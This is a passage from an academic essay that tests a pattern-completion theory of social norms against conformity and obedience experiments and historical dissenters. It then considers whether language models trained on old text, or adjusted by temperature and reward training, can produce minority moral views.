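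Dissent should also cluster at moments that fit a familiar script for refusing, where a script is the usual course of events in a known kind of situation. People should continue the pattern of whichever group they identify with, and extra examples of conformity should never make dissent more likely.

In one rival theory, rational choice, another person's refusal matters because it is evidence about what is true or how severe the penalty will be. In another, Turiel's, people respond directly to harm. If he is right, refusals should depend mainly on how much the practice hurts someone.

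### Asch's lines

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes experiments in which seven to nine male college students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of them worked for Asch, and these confederates all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects went along with the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, but about a quarter of them never did.

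*Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises psychologists for usually presenting these experiments as a demonstration of conformity, although most of the answers in the critical rounds were independent. A defender of the reply has to explain those answers, because local practice favoured the wrong line in all of those rounds. The defender can say that the subjects were completing the pattern "report what you see", which people practise from childhood. This fits very well the subjects who told Asch they had come to believe that the majority was right but felt obliged to say what they saw. Others held out because they trusted their own judgement, and for them the pattern explains no more than the simpler idea that people usually say what they believe.

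When Asch gave the subject one truthful partner, errors fell to a quarter of their former rate. If errors had fallen only in proportion to the majority's share of the group, one ally among seven other people would have reduced them from 36.8% to about 32%. The reply implies a fall, but it explains the size only if the partner reminded subjects of a rule they already knew. Other theories also imply a fall, because a partner provides further evidence about the lines and spares the subject the embarrassment of being the only one to disagree.

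Asch then tried partners who disagreed with the majority but were also wrong. In one version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and the dissenter chose an even worse one. Errors dropped to 9%. Subjects who answered correctly had heard somebody disagree, but nobody else had named the correct line. This fits a higher-order pattern such as "people here say what they think", and is hard to reconcile with any version of the theory in which people copy particular acts. In the other version, the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose a moderately wrong one. Errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate, so some subjects seem to have copied the dissenter's answer. The theory can accommodate both results, but Asch could not have used it to predict which dissenter would reduce errors more.

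The size of the majority also mattered less than it would if subjects simply counted precedents. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate hardly changed with larger majorities, and was 31.2% against 15 opponents. Many of those who yielded suspected that the others were following the first person to answer. If so, the later answers were copies and added little evidence. That would explain the levelling off, but the explanation applies equally well to a rational observer trying to find out which line is right.

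In another experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 subjects made no errors. After he switched, they yielded about as often as people who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less than when he joined the majority. The reply predicts that a partner's example will keep working from memory, as it did after he left. His switch set a new precedent for giving in, which can explain why the earlier ones stopped working. But the subjects could also remember six rounds of their own dissent, and they yielded anyway. Six rounds is very little practice, so the result does not refute the claim that years of practice make a principle stronger.

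Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. A meta-analysis they cite found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. When Franzen and Mader paid participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate fell to 25%. Rational-choice theory predicts such a fall. A defender of the theory of appropriateness can say that payment turned the task into a test of accuracy, but could have given a similar explanation if payment had made no difference.

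Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions and randomised whether the people working for them said yes or no. This is close to the test of rewritten precedents, since only the example differed between the groups. On average, participants were 38 percentage points more likely to say yes when everyone else said yes than when everyone else said no. On more power for trade unions, the figures were 72% and 29%. The theory predicted this effect, but not who would hold out. Of the personality measures the researchers tried, only openness was clearly related to yielding less. They had no condition with an ally, so the study does not show whether one dissenter matters as much for political opinions as for judging lines.

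### Milgram's refusing peers

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told men from the New Haven area to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was working for Milgram and received no shocks, but he protested and demanded to be let out. Of the 40 men who sat at the machine alone, 26 continued to 450 volts.

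In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965), each participant worked with two confederates posing as fellow teachers. In one version, the first confederate refused to go on after 150 volts and the second after 210. Only four of the 40 participants then continued to the end. In another version, both confederates obeyed throughout and disapproved if the participant tried to stop. Milgram recorded the last shock each man gave, so we can compare when they stopped.

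| Last shock given | Alone | Two peers refuse | Two peers obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 150 volts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 150 to 195 volts | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| 210 volts | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 225 to 435 volts | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 450 volts (fully obedient) | 26 | 4 | 29 |

The totals support the reply, since two examples of refusal raised the number who defied the experimenter from 14 to 36. The timing fits it less well. If the reply is right, the first peer's refusal should have made most of the difference, but only three men stopped at once, fewer than the six who stopped at the same voltage when alone. By the time the second peer refused, 13 men had stopped, compared with eight of those working alone, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. After the second refusal, 12 of the remaining 27 stopped immediately. The theory does not explain why people should need two examples here when one ally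 was enough in Asch's experiments, even if a defender could say that a single refusal looks like an oddity rather than a pattern.

Jerry Burger tested the effect of one peer's refusal in a partial replication published in 2009, which ended at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Among people who watched a peer quit at 90 volts, 63% were ready to continue past 150, compared with 70% of those who saw nobody quit. The groups had only 30 and 40 people, so he could have missed a moderate effect. The peer also quit before the learner had asked to be released, so the peer may have seemed squeamish rather than principled.

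Besides adding a precedent, the second refusal in Milgram's experiment left the participant alone at the machine, with nobody to share the responsibility. It also showed him again that nothing bad happened to people who refused, and it made the experimenter look weaker. A rational-choice theorist could explain the sudden rise in refusals by these last two changes. To separate them from the effect of precedent, researchers could vary whether participants learn what happened to the people who refused.

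Of the 36 defiant participants, 27 thought they would have stopped without their peers' example, four called the example decisive, and five were unsure. Yet only 14 of the 40 participants tested alone stopped, so many of the 27 were probably mistaken. This answers one objection to the reply, because a dissenter who denies following anyone's example may still have followed one. It also means that a dissenter who names a precedent may be wrong about what moved her.

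The peers who obeyed made little difference. Full obedience rose only from 26 men to 29, which is well within chance, although a theory based on precedent would lead us to expect a larger rise. Milgram suggested that everyone the peers could have influenced was already obeying the experimenter. Defenders of the reply can use the same explanation, but they still need to find a pattern for the 11 men who stopped with an obedient peer on either side of them.

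Another of Milgram's results is a problem for the wider theory. He described the experiment to 40 other adults and asked what they would do. All of them expected to stop by 300 volts. If people act by predicting what they will do next, their forecasts should match their actions better than this. The theory's defenders can plausibly reply that a description does not put the same things into the workspace as a stern experimenter in the room does, but this reply also casts doubt on forecasts of dissent that researchers make by giving a language model a written description of the situation.

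### The learner's demand to be released

Of the 14 men who defied the experimenter when alone, six stopped after the 150-volt shock, when the learner first protested vehemently. In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008), Dominic Packer combined data from eight of Milgram's experiments and found that in all of them people were most likely to disobey at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. In experiments where more people stopped at that point, fewer obeyed overall, but the number who stopped at other points did not vary with overall obedience in this way. The learner's increasingly intense expressions of pain were not associated with disobedience. Packer suggested that those who stopped thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

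This result supports the reply better than any other in the obedience experiments. Most adults know the script in which a volunteer asks to stop and the others let him, and it first applies at 150 volts. A defender could also have predicted that point. When Milgram asked 20 undergraduates when a participant *ought* to stop, their median answer was 150 volts, and nine of the 40 people who forecast their own behaviour chose that level. If participants had been responding to the learner's suffering, we would expect more of them to stop as his cries grew worse.

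But the people who felt most for the learner may have left at 150 volts, leaving only those less affected by pain to hear the later cries. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence against empathy than it looks. The script account also has to explain why so few people stopped afterwards, even though the learner kept demanding to be released. One explanation of obedience listed in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* is that people tend to continue whatever they have started. The theory of appropriateness can include this tendency, because every shock a participant gives becomes a precedent for the next. Researchers could test this by having some participants take over the machine at 165 volts, after someone else has ignored the learner's first demand. If people kept going because of their own earlier shocks, these newcomers should stop more often when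 the learner next asks to be let out.

### Identifying with science or with the learner

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject the idea that Milgram's participants obeyed blindly. They point out that across some 30 versions of the experiment, the share who went to 450 volts ranged from none to nearly all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of these versions and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed to the end. Pressure from peers to disobey was one of eight features that affected the rate, along with the experimenter's legitimacy and how near the participant was to the learner.

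According to Haslam and Reicher, participants heard incompatible demands from the experimenter and the learner. They followed the experimenter to the extent that they identified with science and believed the study was worthwhile, and the learner to the extent that they identified with him as a fellow member of the community. In terms of the theory of appropriateness, they were deciding what sort of person they were in that situation. The reply predicts that a participant who sees himself as a helper of science will continue, while one who sees himself as the learner's neighbour will refuse.

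People who hesitated tended to go on when the experimenter told them that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. If people simply obeyed authority, the direct order should have worked at least as well. But he used it only after gentler requests had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most reluctant.

Milgram did not measure identification, so researchers gave present-day observers his descriptions of the different versions of the experiment and asked how strongly each would make a participant identify with the experimenter and with the learner. *Shock Treatment* reports that obedience was higher in versions where the observers expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more with the learner. It also acknowledges that the ratings were made after the fact. Observers who could guess which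 versions had produced the most obedience might have adjusted their ratings to match.

A better test manipulates identification before anyone obeys. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told some participants that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science, which people see as less typical of science. In an online task modelled on Milgram's, the neuroscience group completed more trials in the first two studies but not in the third. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* reports that identifying with the science affected participants' stress and how much they helped the learner. But its researchers had made no specific predictions and do not count the results as support for their account. The evidence that identification causes obedience is suggestive but inconsistent.

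What people have practised may also affect whether they dissent. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* describes a 2025 study in which an experimenter ordered officer cadets to give someone shocks over many trials. In one part of the study, 62% of the 53 cadets refused on at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75% of civilians in earlier research. In the other part, the figures were 66% and 71%. The reply predicts lower figures for people whose training has consisted largely of following orders, but so does the rival explanation that obedient people are more likely to join the army. Testing the cadets before and after their training would help separate the two.

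### Moral conviction against a majority

In experiments published in 2003, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues told Australian students that most people at their university either shared or opposed their view on the legal recognition of gay couples, or on a government apology to Aboriginal people. Students with a weak moral basis for their view shifted towards the supposed majority in how they said they would act privately. Those with a strong moral basis did not, and they said they were more likely to speak out when they thought they were in the minority.

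This last result counts against the reply. More precedents for the opposing view made these students more determined to dissent, the opposite of what the definition of convention sensitivity requires. If a defender explains this with the pattern "speak up when your side is losing", then the theory would have fitted a fall in dissent as well as a rise. Someone who thinks that moral conviction motivates people to protect a cause would have predicted the rise.

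The reversal may not extend far beyond intentions. Hornsey and two colleagues repeated the apology experiment in 2007 and added one on voluntary euthanasia. Students with strong moral views again intended to speak out more when they were in the minority, but being in the minority had no such effect on what they actually did. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka also point out in *Opposing torture* (2012) that the students had only read about a majority and did not have to face one.

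Aramovich and colleagues therefore put people into what looked like a live group. Their 163 participants were American psychology students who had said beforehand that they opposed using methods such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Each student joined four simulated group members over a computer network, expecting to meet them for a discussion afterwards. In one condition all four supported torture, and in the other, one slightly opposed it. The student always gave an opinion last.

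The group greatly reduced opposition. Of the participants, 80% expressed less opposition than before, 17% the same amount, and 2% more. The average fell from 2.28 to 0.20 on a scale from 3 (strong opposition) to −3 (strong support). It was almost the same, 0.23, when participants gave their opinion again in private, so they were probably not just being polite. However, the 2% figure understates how many people reacted against the majority, because anyone who began at "strongly oppose" could not express more opposition.

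Students who felt that their opinion reflected their core moral values conformed less. Each extra point on a five-point scale of moral conviction reduced the shift by about 0.32 points, even after allowing for how certain the students were and how important they considered the issue. But moral conviction explained only another 2% of the variation. One mild ally reduced the shift by 0.86 points, about as much as 2.7 extra points of conviction. The reply predicted the ally's effect but not the effect of conviction, though it can accommodate that effect by treating moral values as a well-practised higher-order pattern. Aramovich and colleagues did predict it, because they think people experience moral convictions much like facts, on which the opinions of others have little bearing.

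If strong convictions made people indifferent to precedent, though, an ally should have helped the most convinced students less than the others, and the researchers found no such difference. This supports the reply by suggesting that even people with strong convictions respond to someone else's example, but 163 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Students who connected their opposition to torture more closely with their religious beliefs moved slightly further towards the group in public. This counts against the reply, which treats a religious tradition as a source of dissent, but the effect was small, and in private it was not clearly different from zero. The researchers did not ask what each student's religion taught about torture. A student whose church had never mentioned torture may have had no religious pattern to complete.

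### Preschoolers and a wrong majority

Adults have had decades to absorb moral rules, so a defender of the reply can nearly always suppose that they learned their convictions from others. This is harder to suppose about young children. In 2016, Elizabeth Kim and colleagues adapted Asch's method for 132 preschoolers with an average age of nearly four. The children judged whether moral violations and breaches of social convention were acceptable, and also compared the lengths of lines. They did this first alone, then again after seeing four other children consistently give the wrong answer.

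The preschoolers yielded to some extent on all three tasks, but most on conventions. Older children resisted better than younger ones on moral questions and lines, but not on conventions. Turiel's theory predicts this kind of difference, since it holds that children can see harm for themselves. The line results fit too, because a child can check a line by looking at it.

The same number of peers contradicted the children on each task, so precedents in the room cannot explain why the children yielded more on conventions. A defender can explain the difference by suggesting that adults react more strongly to hitting than to bad manners, so that even a four-year-old remembers more sanctions for moral offences. Researchers could check this by recording how parents respond to each kind of offence at home, then testing the same children against a wrong majority. If children whose parents had corrected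 both kinds about equally still held out more firmly on the moral questions, the memory of past sanctions would not explain the difference.

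## Where does the first dissenter find a pattern to complete?

In Asch's and Milgram's experiments, the researchers hired people to supply the dissenting example. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to refuse first, and the reply does not easily explain why that person refuses. Suppose Alice refuses apples because her village does, and the villagers learned to refuse them from their parents. If we keep going back, we reach someone who refused an apple when nobody she knew of had done so. Every minority pattern once had no followers, so following the pattern cannot explain how it began.

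There may not always have been a first person to disapprove of a practice. Nobody was the first speaker of French, because Latin changed in steps too small for its speakers to notice. A village might likewise have drifted over generations from disliking apples to disapproving of eating them. But dissent is deliberate, so drift doesn't explain someone who turns against a practice that she and everyone she knows have always taken part in.

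Leibo and colleagues begin with adults who have already absorbed a culture, and they accept that their approach has "less to say about the primordial origins of culture". Although this excuses them from explaining the first human customs, they still need to explain Benjamin Lay, who was a culturally competent adult when he turned against slavery.

### How alone were Lay and Bentham?

Lay is a weaker example of a first dissenter than his reputation suggests. Quaker opposition to slavery was already decades old when he reached Pennsylvania. Another Philadelphia Quaker, Ralph Sandiford, had published a book against slavery in 1729, and Lay visited him during his last illness. Lay's wife Sarah, a Quaker minister, shared his views.

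His opposition began earlier, in Barbados, where he and Sarah kept a shop around 1720. According to Marcus Rediker's biography *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* (2017), they gave food to enslaved people, who described how their masters treated them. Here too, Lay was far from the first to object. He looks solitary only if we ignore the opinions of enslaved people, who had planned uprisings on the island in 1675 and 1692.

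Many other first dissenters may have learned their position from the people whom a practice harmed. But this only moves the regress back a step, to where the victims found their pattern. They may not have needed one to hate being whipped. Thinking that nobody should be a slave goes further than hating one's own slavery, but pain and fear could have started the thought without any precedent. If so, pain and fear did something that the theory of appropriateness attributes to learned patterns.

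The philosopher Jeremy Bentham was more isolated. Around 1785 he wrote an essay arguing that sex between men harmed nobody and that the law should not punish it. English courts could hang men for it at the time. Bentham feared that publication would damage his reputation and kept the essay to himself. It was not published in full until 1978.

Yet Bentham had plenty of material. He cited the ancient Greeks and Romans, among whom such relationships were common. Montesquieu and Cesare Beccaria had already questioned how severely the law treated these men, although neither defended what they did. An English writer, Thomas Cannon, had published a pamphlet on the subject in 1749, but the authorities suppressed it and Bentham may never have seen it. In 1726 William Brown, a London labourer arrested for approaching a man, told the constables he saw no crime in doing what he liked with his own body.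 So Bentham's position was not entirely new, but he probably could not expect any living group to approve of it.

### Old patterns in new combinations

A dissenter can reach a new position by combining old patterns. In the formal model, Bentham's workspace could contain "an act that harms nobody should not be a crime" and "these men harm nobody". The pattern-completion network *p* would continue from these two strings to his conclusion, even if it had never received them together. Such opportunities are common because a culture with 100 principles and 1,000 practices has 100,000 possible pairings, and its members will have discussed only some of them. Mackie's moral reformers, who extend rules that people already accept, work this way.

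Recombination needs no second mechanism, and in Bentham's case an observer might even have predicted it. He was working through the criminal law offence by offence, asking what harm each one did. Someone who knew this in 1780 could have forecast that he would eventually reach this offence and apply the same test. His answer would have been harder to forecast. Montesquieu thought such relationships weakened men, and Voltaire thought they threatened the population. Bentham considered both claims and rejected them, but he could have accepted either and left the law alone without giving up his principle.

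Recombination also makes the reply easier to abuse. In the earlier example of Alice's 40 choices, picking a tradition from 1,000 candidates afterwards added 10 bits to the 15.6 needed to record the choices. If a defender may combine any two of those 1,000 patterns, there are 499,500 pairs, and naming one takes 18.9 bits. That brings the total to 34.5 bits, barely below the 35.3 needed if we give Alice a 70% chance of conforming each time. With three patterns, the total rises to 42.9, more than the 40 bits needed if we treat each choice as a coin flip. "She combined things she already knew" is therefore a good explanation only when the defender can say beforehand which things she was likely to combine, as one could for Bentham.

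### Rorty on new vocabularies

In his 1990 lecture "Feminism and Pragmatism", the philosopher Richard Rorty argues that people may not see an injustice as one, even when they suffer it, until somebody invents a new way to describe it. He doubts that anyone can invent such a description alone. A woman who describes her life in terms nobody else accepts has no authority over her own words, because she cannot tell whether she is seeing something new or raving. To gain that authority, she has to hear her statements as part of a shared practice. Rorty therefore thinks that new moral vocabularies grow in small groups that withdraw somewhat from the rest of society, as early Christians and seventeenth-century followers of Copernicus did.

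The history of the term "sexual harassment", which Susan Brownmiller describes in her memoir *In Our Time* (1999), fits his account well. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she didn't know how to describe her reason for leaving, so she wrote that it was personal. She later met a group of women who found that they had all been through something similar. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before settling on "sexual harassment", which covered both subtle and blatant behaviour.

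Everything the group did fits within pattern completion. They put the ordinary word "harassment" to a new use, each woman continued what the others had said, and their approval was a sanction in favour of the new term. Leibo and colleagues, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, describe scientific revolutions similarly. A new approach wins when its supporters set up their own journals and circles of reviewers, who then approve work the old reviewers would have rejected.

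But Wood left her job before anyone had the term. Talking with the group explains how she came to see her treatment as a wrong that others had also suffered, and how she could defend her decision to strangers, but not why she walked out. To explain that, the theory would have to include her distress in the workspace, as it includes Alice's hunger, and leaving would have to be the usual response to such distress. It may be, but most of the women in the group had presumably felt distress and stayed.

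Rorty's account also makes it hard to classify Bentham, who wrote without such a group. Bentham seems to have been quite sure of his argument, since he returned to the subject for decades and wrote hundreds of pages on it. If Rorty is right, he could not have been sure that it was more than an eccentricity. But Bentham may not have needed a new vocabulary, because he had the established one of pleasure, pain and harm. Rorty's claim is more plausible for dissenters who cannot state their objection in words their opponents already use.

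### Mead's "I"

George Herbert Mead, who described a higher community that "out-votes" the actual one, also tried to explain how individuals change their society. He divides the self into the "me", the organised set of attitudes a person takes over from the community, and the "I", the person's response to those attitudes. In *Mind Self and Society*, Mead says novelty comes from the "I". However carefully we plan, we learn what the "I" will do only after it has acted, and a person "astonishes himself by his conduct" as much as he astonishes others. Mead gives Einstein as an example of someone who made a great change, but he thinks countless people make similar changes too small to notice.

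On one reading, the theory of appropriateness already includes the "I" as the random draw that determines each action. Nobody, including the actor, knows what the action will be until the draw. Even a very unlikely completion could turn up somewhere in a large population. If one person in a million produced a particular new objection each year, a country of eight million would have about eight new objectors a year.

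Chance alone wouldn't give a dissenter a conviction, but a remark she made almost at random could harden into one if she remembered it as a precedent and had reasons to return to it. If so, first dissents should be tentative and later ones firmer. Early diaries and drafts could be used to test this prediction. Memoirs would be poor evidence because their writers already know what they came to believe.

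On another reading, the "I" includes impulses that no community instilled, such as disgust at a whipping or affection for an outsider. These impulses would be a second mechanism that explains the first dissenter more easily, but the defender would have to give up the claim that learned patterns account for the dissenter's refusal.

Mead doesn't clearly commit to either reading, and neither helps with prediction. If even the actor learns what the "I" will do only afterwards, a researcher cannot name it beforehand. Mead's claim that each self reflects the whole society from its own position in it is more useful. Two people can learn the same culture and still connect different parts of it because they hold different positions, such as cooking the dinner or eating it. A researcher can record these positions in advance, and could check whether new objections come more often from people who see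 both a principle and those it leaves out.

### How one refuser becomes a quarter of the group

The best-known experiment on minorities tested how a new convention spreads, but not who starts it. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues formed ten online groups of between 20 and 30 people. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name. Minorities below about 25% of the group failed to change the name, while larger ones reached the tipping point that Leibo and colleagues cite.

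The number of confederates matters a great deal in a model by Centola and colleagues, in which people choose a name according to what their recent partners have used. Suppose there are 24 people, and each remembers 12 rounds and switches when most of those 12 partners used the new name. With six confederates using the new name, the chance that at least seven of a given member's last 12 encounters were with confederates is about 1 in 55. That will soon happen to somebody, and each person who switches makes it more likely that others will too. With a single confederate, the chance is about 1 in 5 million.

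The experiment doesn't show who starts, because the researchers recruited the minority, gave it the new name and told it never to give in. The 25% figure also doesn't transfer directly to moral dissent, because nobody cares what a face is called, each person's earnings depended on agreeing with the next partner, and the confederates had nothing to lose. Researchers have since run similar naming games with groups of language models, and again supplied the committed minority themselves.

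The calculation makes the first dissenter harder to explain. If people only counted precedents, one refuser among 24 would almost never convert anyone, and all 12 partners she remembered would have used the old name. Her refusal has to come from something other than how often she has seen each name used.

### Language models that stop at a date

Leibo and colleagues treat a language model trained on a culture's writing as a stand-in for *p*, so researchers could test whether recombination is enough. They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it could produce a moral position that nobody had yet put in writing. Leibo and colleagues remark that a model trained only on material from 1950 would absorb very different implicit norms about gender relations and authority from one trained on material from 2025, but they do not discuss whether the 1950 model could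 object to any of those norms.

Prompting a modern model to pretend that it is 1950 doesn't remove hindsight from its answers, because a trained model cannot forget, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs*. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its makers propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter or general relativity. One could ask the same about later moral positions.

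So far, these models mostly repeat the views of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off that reproduces its sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 complete sentences on 12 contested subjects, including interracial marriage, contraception and women in high political office. Their completions took opposite sides on ten. Talkie's completion called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony.

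Yakura and colleagues wanted answers that volunteers could learn to predict, so they drew 25 completions for each sentence and prioritised the side that appeared most often. The rare completions matter more for the problem of the first dissenter. The volunteers also noticed that Talkie's completions supported equality in the abstract but not in judgements about particular groups. A reformer could use the general principle to argue against those judgements. Researchers could prompt the model with both statements and count how often its completions extend the principle to the group and how often they make an exception.

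Slavery and women's suffrage are poor subjects for a test with these cut-offs. By 1913, abolitionists and suffragists had been publishing for generations, so a model that agreed with them could be repeating what it had read. Empire is a poor subject for the same reason. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer as a writer in a stated position between 1831 and 1930 would have. One of its 866 questions asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The expected answer is that of an Indian nationalist historian in 1922, who replied that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A model that gave this answer would be following an existing minority pattern.

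Current models have difficulty expressing even minority views that already existed. Underwood and colleagues tested models on questions that called for a short passage from a given viewpoint, comparing the probabilities each model assigned to several possible answers. The raw version of Talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability on 24.9% of these questions, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on the modern web. No model they tested was fully persuasive. A model's failure to produce a new minority view is therefore weak evidence that recombination is not enough.

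A success would also be hard to interpret, because later text can leak into the training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of text, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and when they trained the model to answer questions, they allowed only answers that used words from a given old passage and common function words. Yet an early version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, whose volumes had passed the date filter because the series began in 1789.

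Luo and colleagues then questioned five families of historical models about events after their cut-offs. No model gave correct details about more than 0.9% of them. These low scores partly reflect poor recall rather than clean training data, since even Talkie could correctly date and describe only 34.5% of the *earlier* events. Values are harder to check than facts. A 1913 model that names the Civil Rights Act was certainly trained on later text, but one that calls segregation unjust may have derived that view from the Declaration of Independence or from a stray book printed in 1965. Talkie could also have absorbed modern values during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because Levine and colleagues used present-day Claude models to judge its answers and converse with it. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic.

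It is just as hard to establish that a position was missing from the period. TypewriterLM's training text includes records of trials at the Old Bailey in London, where William Brown's remark about his own body came out, but other views never reached print. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that 70 copies of Talkie, when asked who they were, mostly described themselves as men, many of them in London, with professions such as physician and journalist. When Talkie was asked 100 times what year it was, its median answer was about 1860. Such a model's training text contains very little by people like those who talked to Lay in Barbados. If the model failed to object to slavery, the objection might still have been common among people whose words nobody printed.

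Bentham's essay would make a good test because it records a dissenting argument that he kept out of print. Researchers could train a model on text from before 1785, word the question neutrally, and measure how much probability the model assigns to his conclusion. They should compare this with conclusions that were equally unusual for the period but that nobody went on to defend, since the result would prove nothing if the model rated any novel conclusion as probable. They could then retrain it without the Greek and Roman authors, or without the writers on pleasure and harm, to see which sources the conclusion depends on. The main obstacle is the shortage of early text, as most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the nineteenth century.

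If the model favoured Bentham's conclusion over the others, the first dissenter could be explained in principle, though Bentham himself might have reached the conclusion in another way. If the model could reproduce the period's other arguments well but didn't favour his conclusion, defenders of the reply would have to look for something he had that was missing from the books, such as a friend whom the law threatened.

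## Can language models produce minority and dissenting views?

A model trained only on old text might show whether prediction can reach a view that nobody had yet published. It is easier to test whether models can produce minority views that people already hold and have written about. The reply works only if the network *p*, which a language model stands in for, can continue a dissenter's pattern as well as a conformist's. If models could only give the majority's answer, that would count against the reply, unless the models are poor stand-ins for *p*.

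### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose that 8% of a country's adults think it is always wrong to fight in a war. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could represent their view. It has distributional pluralism if it gives their view in about 8% of its answers. It has steerable pluralism if it faithfully gives their view when asked to answer as, say, a Quaker. It has Overton pluralism if it lists all the reasonable answers, including the pacifist one. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time.

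A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and each leaves out some dissenters. Distributional pluralism depends on the population. Pacifism may have the support of 8% of the country, nearly all of a Quaker meeting and hardly anyone in an army barracks. For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it. Bentham's view that the law should not punish sex between men would have failed the popularity test in 1785, so only his arguments could have qualified it as reasonable. Steering requires a description, and a broad label such as "Quaker" can lead to a stereotype. Still, steering matters most to the reply, which holds that Alice refuses the apple because her village has entered her workspace.

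### How an 8% view shrinks

A model may have learned the 8% figure exactly and still rarely give the pacifist answer. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature *T*, the software raises each answer's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. If there are only two possible answers, squaring gives 0.0064 for the pacifist one and 0.8464 for the other, so after rescaling the pacifist answer has a probability of 0.75%. A sample of 100 answers would include about eight pacifist ones at temperature 1, but at 0.5 it would have a 47% chance of including none.

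Post-training can have a similar effect. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to increase its reward while keeping it close to its raw version. If the raw model gives an answer probability *p* and the answer receives reward *r*, the optimal model gives it a probability proportional to *p* × exp(*r*/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to the raw version. Suppose the majority answer receives 0.2 more reward than the pacifist answer and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the majority answer's relative weight by e², or about 7.4, and the pacifist answer's probability falls to about 1.2%.

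Under the standard formula for reward models, set out in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025), a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the majority answer in only 55% of comparisons. If they leaned the other way by the same amount, training would raise the pacifist answer to 39%. This kind of reward training is not inherently biased against minority views, but it can turn a slight preference among raters into a large difference in the answers people get.

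Adding context can make the minority view likely again. Suppose that in the training text, the description "a Quaker writing in 1750" is 50 times as likely to come before a pacifist answer as before a non-pacifist one. By Bayes' rule, adding the description multiplies the odds of a pacifist answer by 50, from 8 to 92 up to 400 to 92. The table applies this calculation to each case, assuming that reward training doesn't change the description's influence.

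| Share of pacifist answers | No description | "A Quaker writing in 1750" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model, temperature 1 | 8% | 81% |
| Raw model, temperature 0.5 | 0.75% | 95% |
| After reward training, temperature 1 | 1.2% | 37% |
| After reward training, temperature 0.5 | 0.014% | 26% |

In the raw model, a low temperature favours whichever answer is already more likely, so it makes the pacifist answer rarer without the description and more common with it. Quakers officially taught pacifism, so 95% may not be far wrong there. The same figure for opposition to slavery would be a caricature, because plenty of Quakers still owned slaves in 1750. Much more has since been written about the abolitionist John Woolman than about those slave owners, so a model trained on later text could portray nearly every Quaker of the time as an abolitionist.

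Rare views may also become rarer from one model to the next. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) that training new models on the output of older ones cuts off the tails of the distribution, where the views of marginalised communities often lie. If a model learned only from answers sampled at temperature 0.5 and people then sampled it at 0.5, the 8% view would appear about once in 17,500 answers. Real training data still contains a lot of human writing, so the loss should be much slower.

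### Raw models, post-trained models and their raters

OpinionQA, a benchmark that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023 from American opinion surveys, gave early evidence that post-training makes models reflect the spread of public opinion less closely. Those models are now obsolete, but the difference persists in newer ones.

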